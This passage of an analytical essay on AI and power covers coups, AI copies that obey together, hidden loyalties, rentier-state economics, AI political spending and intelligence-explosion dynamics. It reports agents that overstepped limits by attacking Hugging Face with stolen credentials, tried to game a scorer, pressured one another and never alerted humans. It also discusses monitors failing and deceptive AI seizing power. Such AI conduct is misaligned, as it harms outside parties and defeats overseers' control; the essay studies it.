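A ruler with the strong army in the first row faces a coup. He can prevent it by cutting the army to a quarter of its size, but then the outside threat defeats it half the time instead of a fifth of the time. In the third row, the army is strong again, but the general stays loyal because he would probably lose whatever he seized. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always find a mix of rewards and limits that keeps the general loyal, though the army is sometimes weaker than the ruler would like. Coups happen when the general knows more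 than the ruler. For example, a ruler who expects a threat of 6 and builds the large army is in danger if the general has learned that the threat is only 0.5.

AI could make a dictator safer from a coup even before it replaced any soldiers. With good AI analysts, he could check his generals' claims about the enemy and so give them no more force than they needed. If he had fully automated forces that would not try to seize power, he could make them as strong as he liked. He would then have to worry about anyone who could change their software, including an engineer who had secretly programmed it to be loyal to someone else.

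### Refusing an order

The rest of society also depends on subordinates, because they can refuse a leader's orders. On October 20, 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding White House tapes in the Watergate inquiry. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the third in line, then dismissed Cox, but the outcry over the events, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, pushed Nixon into giving up some tapes and accepting a new special prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

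A plot that needs many people runs a high risk of meeting someone like Richardson. Suppose each of n people independently refuses an unlawful order with a probability of only 1%. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.99ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone complies is 37% for 100 people and 0.7% for 500. If a plotter chooses people carefully enough to reduce each person's chance of refusing to 0.1%, the chance that all 500 comply rises to 61%.

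The calculation changes if the 500 are copies of one AI model. They share the same training, so if one copy obeys the order, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, all copies make the same decision, and the chance that none refuses is 99% whether the plotter uses one copy or a million. The same correlation could protect the public if the developer had reliably trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, because then all the copies would refuse.

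Real cases fall between these extremes. Soldiers and officials do not decide independently, because they watch what their colleagues do. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) describes coups as coordination problems in which officers try to join the side they expect the others to join. Early refusal or compliance can therefore spread. Copies of a model are not perfectly uniform either, since each may receive different documents and models generate text partly at random.

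A refusal is also more likely to stop an order when the people refusing are hard to replace. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him and later imprisoned him, and other officers took the troops in. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. The plotters could not easily replace a specialised unit in that time. A leader whose AI system refused an order might be able to retrain it or switch to another model, and the public might never hear of the refusal.

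### Staff who answer to one leader

Davidson and colleagues use the term "singular loyalty" to describe an AI workforce that answers to one person or a small group instead of to the law or the institution. A leader could openly demand this loyalty as part of the AI systems' job.

In one of their scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will then do things that are legal but dangerous, such as giving the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to the chief executive. In another scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks that the directives are lawful. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts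 let him continue.

An army could acquire the same kind of loyalty without anyone planning it. In the military scenario, tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders. Nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. This makes no difference for months because his orders are lawful. Then he orders the robots to seal off the legislature, a court forbids it, and his lawyers reply that the court has no authority over military deployments. A human officer could delay, ask colleagues what they intended to do, or remember an oath to the constitution. The robots' behaviour depends on how their training generalises to a situation that nobody specified, and they will sometimes obey him.

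It is hard to write the missing rule for what robots should do when someone disputes an order. If they stopped at every dispute, a single judge or a forged court document could disable an army in wartime. But if they followed the chain of command until every appeal had ended, a president could finish a coup before then. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually have less information about their situation than people do, which makes them easier to fool. A president could tell the robots that terrorists had taken the legislature, and the robots might have no independent way to check.

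These scenarios assume that the leader wins the argument about whom the AI should obey, but the leader might lose it. Legislators, judges and military lawyers would examine such systems closely and press for limits. A leader might also accept limits for selfish reasons, because a successor would inherit the same obedient workforce. Davidson and colleagues point out that George Washington declined to seek a third term, and that the US Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block legislation, even though a simple majority could abolish it. Such restraint makes sense for people who expect to lose power someday, but it appeals less to a president who thinks AI will keep him in office. It also has less appeal during a war, when leaders find it easier to postpone legal objections.

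The people who help such a leader also have reason to hesitate, because after a coup he could replace them with AI too, including his closest allies. They would be wise to refuse while he still needed them, but each might still help him in the hope of being among the last he replaces.

### Agents that ignored their instructions

The argument so far has assumed that AI systems do exactly what their controller wants. An incident in July 2026 is the best-documented evidence that current systems do not. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone without internet access, and told them to use only the flaw named in their task. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

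Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate by leaving messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores.

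Many of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

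No agent in the transcripts studied alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. If 700 people had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would have been below 0.1%. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, which fits the idea that copies tend to comply or refuse together. But the agents could also read each other's messages, and some saw no easy way to contact anyone, so people in their position might have conformed too.

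The agents also set up their own chain of command. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients passed parts of the work on to others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another. The five-level example leaves out this form of delegation loss, in which instructions from other agents can displace the controller's original order.

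Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until a security alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. The delay was partly due to the usual problems of delegating to people. A team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 did not realise how significant the agent's activity was.

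The incident is weaker evidence about how AI would behave in a ministry or an army. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for a hacking test, and the research model was not meant for release. Its training had also reinforced some increasingly complex forms of cheating. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with achievable work might have followed their instructions. OpenAI has since tightened its controls. Still, the company had more expertise and better access to its own models than most governments would have, and it lost control of them for days.

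This kind of disobedience wouldn't necessarily protect the public from a would-be dictator either. The agents broke rules because they were pursuing success too persistently, and very few declined to do harmful work. A ruler might tolerate an occasional agent exceeding its orders if nearly all of them keep working towards what he asked for.

### Checking millions of agents

The investigators also found it hard to determine what the agents had done. They could not read all of the about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that accounted for the other 5% or so of the attackers. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of lying but could not rule it out.

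Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* at the web forum LessWrong objected that this method would fail if the models really were conspiring. They also complained that OpenAI had set the investigation's dates and questions and could remove confidential material. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

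They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, examining a million agents once would cost around $300 million, and other AI systems would still do nearly all the reading. A controller can't check millions of agents himself, so he has to trust AI to inspect AI or hire people to help. Hiring people brings back subordinates who can object, leak or resign. He could use models from several developers to check one another, which would make a shared fault less likely. But copies of two different OpenAI models joined the same attack, and if he bought from several companies, he would depend on all of them.

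Someone planning a coup would find it even harder to check his AI for hidden aims. He could not ask many experts to examine it, because most of them would oppose the plan if they learned of it, and he would want to act before anyone noticed. Obvious faults in the AI would deter most plotters, but they would go ahead if the faults were hidden. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup carried out with deceptively misaligned AI could well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power for themselves. The ruler would face the guardianship dilemma again, with a guard more capable than any general, and he would already have dismissed the people who might have helped him resist it.

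## Why governments depend on citizens' work and taxes

A ruler with obedient AI guards and officials would still need money, and today most government revenue comes from people who work. Governments tax wages, purchases and the profits of companies that employ people. They also need citizens to keep power stations and hospitals running, and to tolerate their rule. Citizens can refuse by striking, evading taxes, emigrating or rioting, so rulers often find that they lose less by bargaining with them than by fighting them.

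In August 1980, strikes centred on the Gdańsk shipyard forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The strikers had no weapons and no meaningful vote, but the government could not build ships or mine coal without them. If robots could have done that work, the government could have waited until the strikers ran out of money.

AGI could put any government in that position. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would pay little in wages, and the state could collect its revenue from the owners of data centres. A strike would then stop very little, and a tax revolt would matter little because most citizens would have hardly any income to tax.

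### Three versions of the argument

Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's version of his launch essay, that governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He argues that autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and AI could replace the officials and most of the taxpayers. Citizens might still vote but have little say. However, he does not want power spread as widely as possible, because he also worries that any malicious individual could then easily harm millions.

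Kulveit and colleagues focus more on the influence people have because they are needed. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers may extend political rights to them. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of demand. Consumers mostly spend what they earn, so people would matter less both as workers and as customers if AI took over their jobs. If AI systems also did most of the drafting and interpreting of laws, those laws could become too complex for people to use without AI.

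In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people pay taxes, make profits or can threaten those in power. Oil gives a government income that does not depend on its citizens' skills, and AI could do the same for every government and large company. Unlike oil, AI would also staff the ministries and the army, and it would not run out.

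The three accounts disagree about who would gain power and how everyone else would live. Drago and Laine expect that people would remain in charge for a while, and that most others would end up poor or living on charity. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI systems might end up making most decisions, and that people could grow richer for years while losing influence. As remedies, Drago and Laine want to keep ordinary people economically useful and to strengthen democratic institutions before AI revenue arrives, while Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

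Other writers doubt that events would go this far. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objected instead that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be too dangerous for any ruler to control.

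### Why elites extended the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents a formal version of the claim that rulers share power because citizens can threaten them. It argues that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them, because the elites feared revolution and nobody would have believed a promise of future payments.

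Suppose a country has 80 workers who earn $20,000 a year each and 20 members of an elite who earn $120,000 each, for a total of $4 million. If the workers revolt, they take over the economy, but the fighting destroys 44% of it. The remaining $2.24 million gives each worker $28,000 a year, so they are better off revolting than doing nothing.

With the vote, workers could set taxes. Suppose 50% is the highest rate they would choose, because above it people would switch to work the state cannot tax. The tax raises $2 million, and the government pays $20,000 to each of the 100 people. A worker then has

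$10,000 after tax + $20,000 = $30,000

Workers therefore prefer the vote to a revolution, and so does the elite, which would lose everything in a revolution. But the elite would like it even better to keep power and pay workers the extra $10,000 only in years when they are organised enough to revolt. If that happens in one year out of five, workers can expect a long-run average of about

$20,000 + 0.2 × $10,000 = $22,000

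This is less than the $28,000 they could get by revolting now, so in the model the elite has to give them the vote, which it cannot take back next year.

If workers could organise in nine years out of ten, they would average $29,000 from temporary payments and would not need to revolt. A constant threat of revolt can therefore produce welfare payments without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state instead of extending the vote. Rulers can sometimes withdraw a concession, as Poland's government did in December 1981 when it imposed martial law and suspended Solidarity.

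The history fits the theory fairly well. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But the same reforms could also have happened because elites' values changed, competing factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably played a part, especially in votes for women, but they consider revolution the main reason poorer men gained the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

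Aidt and Jensen tested this in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2011), which covers European countries from 1820 to 1938. A government's fear is hard to measure, and unrest at home may result from a debate about reform, so they used revolutions in other countries as a sign of how threatened a government felt. They found that reforms were more likely after these revolutions. The revolutions of 1848 are the best-known case. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms soon afterwards. The article also warns that large demonstrations often produced no obvious reform.

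### A revolt against an automated economy

Falling wages alone would not make the elite safer. If AI cut each worker's income to $5,000, workers would have less to lose from a revolution, so the model would predict more concessions. The argument about AI holds only if a revolt would also do less damage or be less likely to succeed.

Suppose automated security forces stop the workers from seizing anything, so a revolt can only halt the part of the elite's income that depends on human work. The elite's 20 members earn $2.4 million in total. Granting the vote would cost each of them $40,000 a year after the tax and the payment, or $800,000 together. The table compares that cost with the damage from a revolt that lasts as long as the elite refuses to grant the vote, with all other figures unchanged.

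| Share of elite income that needs human work | Yearly loss from a revolt | Most the elite would pay each worker to prevent it | Would it grant the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.16 million | $27,000 | Yes |
| 60% | $1.44 million | $18,000 | Yes |
| 30% | $720,000 | $9,000 | No |
| 10% | $240,000 | $3,000 | No |

The vote is worth $10,000 a year to each worker, so the elite refuses to grant it once less than a third of the elite's income depends on human work. The workers' bargaining power shrinks gradually, and even in the last row, the elite would pay each worker up to $3,000 a year for peace.

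This example probably understates the power of the last people to hold essential jobs. If the remaining 10% of human work included running the electricity grid, a strike could shut down the data centres and cut off nearly all of the elite's income. Rebels could also damage power lines or cooling systems. An elite that understood this would automate or guard these systems first, and would have good reason to pay their staff well until it had finished.

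The model also assumes that voters cannot lose the vote once they have it. Acemoglu and Robinson know that coups happen, but they argue that excluding people becomes harder once political parties exist. So an existing democracy can survive without a threat of revolution every year. The danger is that AI could make it easier to exclude people again, since much of the difficulty comes from the work they could stop doing and from the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

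### What oil money does to democracy

Some governments already earn much of their income without their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and oil producers are the usual example. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their citizens are less likely to move into the kinds of education and work that lead people to demand democracy.

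Comparing countries cannot easily show whether oil causes dictatorship. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a dictator can make his country more dependent on oil by driving away other industries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from long before they produced any oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run and may even have done the opposite.

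Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that they found the harmful effect only after governments began to collect the profits themselves. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits in many producing countries, and governments then nationalised the industry. If Andersen and Ross are right, a large AI industry would not free a government from depending on its citizens' taxes unless the government collected much of its profit.

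Oil discoveries provide another test, because countries have limited control over how much oil they have. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) estimated that three decades after finding 100 billion barrels, a country's level of democracy is almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend. But his estimates became less precise when he measured discoveries per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

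Taken together, these studies suggest that oil money helps some existing autocrats resist democracy, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

Norway is the clearest example of a democracy that oil did not damage. When it found large oil reserves in 1969, it had been independent and democratic since 1905 and had capable officials, working courts and a critical press. The government put the oil money into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per citizen. The United States and other wealthy democracies would also have strong institutions before AI revenue arrived. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so Norway still depends on people who work. No country has shown that democracy can last when the state needs hardly any of its citizens' labour.

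Autocracies also vary in how they treat people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's circle controlled most of the wealth. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. That supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view of why rulers make concessions. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolts much easier to stop, which could give rulers less reason to make concessions.

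### How AI wealth turns into policy

Most AI revenue goes to private companies, and their owners have begun to spend some of it on politics. In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By late September 2026, AI companies and a few of their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups ahead of the November elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

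The industry was divided over regulation. The super PAC network Leading the Future opposes strict regulation and gets most of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safety rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a group in the same network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The company stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections.

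Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives a narrower count of $37.3 million in direct election spending by that network across 50 races. Transfers within the networks cause some of the confusion. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that the main Leading the Future committee paid out $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, so adding those committees' spending to the $52 million counts the same dollars twice.

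The two networks' largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. Together they spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, according to Sledge's (2026) calculation from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores lost. A defeat like this can influence politicians who never face such a campaign, because they can see that a similar law might lose them an election. Advertisers also do not need to persuade voters about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that the industry's groups praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

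Donors can buy access even when they cannot change an election. A law has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so a donor who wants to prevent regulation needs far fewer allies than one who wants a new law. In September 2025 Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, nearly a quarter of what it raised in the second half of that year. In December Trump issued an order intended to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules (Schouten, 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*). The order matched what OpenAI executives had argued for, but Trump already supported rapid AI development, so the timing does not show that the gift changed his policy.

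The general election showed that money can achieve little against unhappy voters. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, gave $486 million, more than any other donor. Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, in a year when Democrats won decisively. Voters were also angry about the economy and the war with Iran, so the election was not simply a vote on AI. But two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

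Leading the Future's success rate looks much better, with at least 41 of its 48 candidates elected to Congress, but many ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. Some winners may not do what the donors hoped. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

Musk's election loss in Texas matters because his businesses depend on the state for permits, water, electricity and tax relief. The governor's office oversaw more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for his companies, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned against generous corporate subsidies (Barrett, 2026, *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*). Even so, the defeat cost Musk little of his fortune of about $875 billion. If he spent 1% of it on an election, he would be giving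 18 times as much as he did this year.

Employees also limited what an AI executive could do with his money. Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected to the group's campaign against Bores. He could have ignored them more easily if AI had been able to do their jobs.

### Votes, shares and jobs

Citizens have some power that does not come from work. A judge can rule for an unemployed person against a minister, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. Retired people are the best evidence. They earn no wages and cannot strike, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is a serious objection to the idea that people lose influence as soon as they stop working. Ball and Kulveit and colleagues would reply that retired people live in states that still need workers, soldiers and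 officials, many of whom expect pensions themselves. Nobody knows whether voters could protect their rights if nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position.

Citizens could also own part of the AI economy. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Sam Altman has separately suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so together they would contribute about $50 billion a year, or roughly $190 for each American adult. Their contributions would grow with their market value, and other large companies would contribute too. Without such a fund, most people would gain little, since the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares.

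Ownership provides income, but it gives citizens leverage only if the government cannot easily take away what they own. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes depends on its citizens, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on state payments. A fund that ministers could freeze would therefore make citizens richer without making them harder to ignore. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving citizens economic leverage similar to workers' power to withhold labour, and taxing AI services to pay for rebates. Money also may not replace everything that people lose with a job. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that welfare payments have not stopped workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties.

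For now, the strongest reply is that people still have jobs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

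Demand for some groups of workers may already be falling. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, mainly because companies had not hired people. Possible causes of that gap include AI, higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring in Canada, where youth hiring fell even in jobs with little exposure to it. These figures are compatible with an early decline in demand for people starting office careers, who already have less bargaining power than experienced staff, but they do not show a collapse in the demand for labour.

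### Signs that citizens are losing leverage

Unemployment could stay low even as workers lost leverage, if they moved into badly paid jobs where a strike would cause little disruption. Labour's share of national income is a better measure of their leverage. If the US share fell from its long-standing 60% to 50% within a decade, while the economy grew rapidly, that would be strong evidence that AI was replacing workers rather than helping them. Another sign would be companies using AI to keep up production through long strikes, which would soon force unions in similar industries to accept worse offers.

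Tax receipts would help show whether a government still needed its workers. In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate taxes about 11%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Drago and Laine suggest watching for governments that start to rely on AI companies for revenue as oil states rely on oil, which supplies 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A high share from AI companies would not by itself show that a government no longer needed its workers, because an AI boom could raise corporate taxes while wages also rose.

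If the theory is right, the political effects should come after the economic ones. Governments that get more of their money from AI should become less willing than similar governments to pay for schools and retraining, and quicker to restrict strikes, protests or voting. Researchers could test this by comparing countries or US states before and after large AI revenues arrive, much as they have done with oil discoveries. If labour's share fell sharply in several democracies and voters still managed to raise taxes on AI companies and block their data centres, as many American voters tried to do in November, citizens' power would depend less on their work than Ball, Drago and Laine believe.

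## How a lead in AI capability grows or shrinks

Rival companies and governments could also stop a controller, as long as their own AI is nearly as good. A developer three months ahead of its rivals might have a small advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how much AI improves in that time.

### When a small lead becomes a large one

A short equation covers the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

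A is a developer's AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent e determines whether progress speeds up as AI gets better. The percentage growth rate is (dA/dt)/A = kA^e.

If e is 0, every developer's capability grows at the same percentage rate, so a developer that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If e is below 0, the leader's capability grows at a lower percentage rate than its rivals' and its lead shrinks. If e is above 0, the leader's capability grows at a higher percentage rate and its lead widens.

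Suppose k is 1, the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower starts at 1.0. With e = −0.5, the leader reaches 36.6 and the follower 36.0 by time 10, so the lead has shrunk from 10% to less than 2%. With e = 1, a developer that starts at A₀ has this capability at time t:

A(t) = A₀ ÷ (1 − A₀t)

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
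| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The leader's capability would become infinite just after time 0.9. That is impossible, so the equation must stop applying before then. Until it does, the lead changes little for most of the period, then grows enormously in a short time.

However, the lead never changes when measured in time. The follower takes 0.09 units of time to grow from 1.0 to 1.1, and it stays that far behind the leader. The lead in time is constant for any value of e, because both developers follow the same path and one started later. A three-month lead can therefore become far more valuable without getting longer.

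This assumes that both developers have the same k and that neither affects the other. In practice, a leader who buys more chips raises its own k, and a follower who copies the leader's methods can reach the same capability faster. Capability also has no natural unit, so a "10% lead" means little outside the example, which is why researchers usually measure real leads in months.

### AI that does AI research

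The main reason to think e could be positive is that AI can help improve AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones. The term now refers to rapid AI progress in which AI does the research and each improvement helps produce the next.

Better AI speeds up research, but the remaining improvements also become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of capability lets a developer do research 1.6 times as fast and makes the next improvement 1.3 times as hard. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 1.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.23, so e = 0.3. If the two numbers were swapped, each doubling would cut the growth rate by about a fifth, and e would be −0.3.

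A public contest illustrates how improvements get harder. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that a further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, with most of that time spent on ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the same money spent on human work would have gained about 4%. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and developers have released better models since that test in July.

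Compute is the other obstacle, because all of a developer's AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. For software alone to drive an intelligence explosion, AI would need to find improvements that require few experiments, or learn more from each one.

### How much progress could fit into a year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the growth rates behind recent progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms add a factor of about 3, and improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another factor of 3. Software therefore contributes about 9-fold a year. If automated research made software progress four times as fast while compute kept growing at its usual rate, one calendar year would bring this many years of ordinary progress:

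(ln 4.5 + 4 × ln 9) ÷ (ln 4.5 + ln 9) ≈ 2.8

The calculation uses logarithms because the gains multiply. The fourfold speed-up is close to the middle of a range that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published in 2025. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), they estimated that software progress currently has the same effect as doubling compute every six months, and that automating AI research would make this progress three to six times as fast. The doubling time would then be one or two months.

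In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. These estimates are judgements based on a model with very uncertain inputs. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models imply even faster progress, with many years' worth in a few months.

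If one developer automates its AI research, a rival could quickly fall further behind even if it does the same soon afterwards. Suppose two developers both double their capability every six months and one is three months ahead, which makes it 1.4 times as capable. The leader then automates its research and starts doubling every month and a half. Three months later, it is four times as capable as the follower. If the follower then automates too and grows at the same rate, the leader will remain four times as capable unless something else closes the gap.

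### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

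METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without help from AI. But METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they test tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

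Outsiders cannot easily check this work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Still, Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

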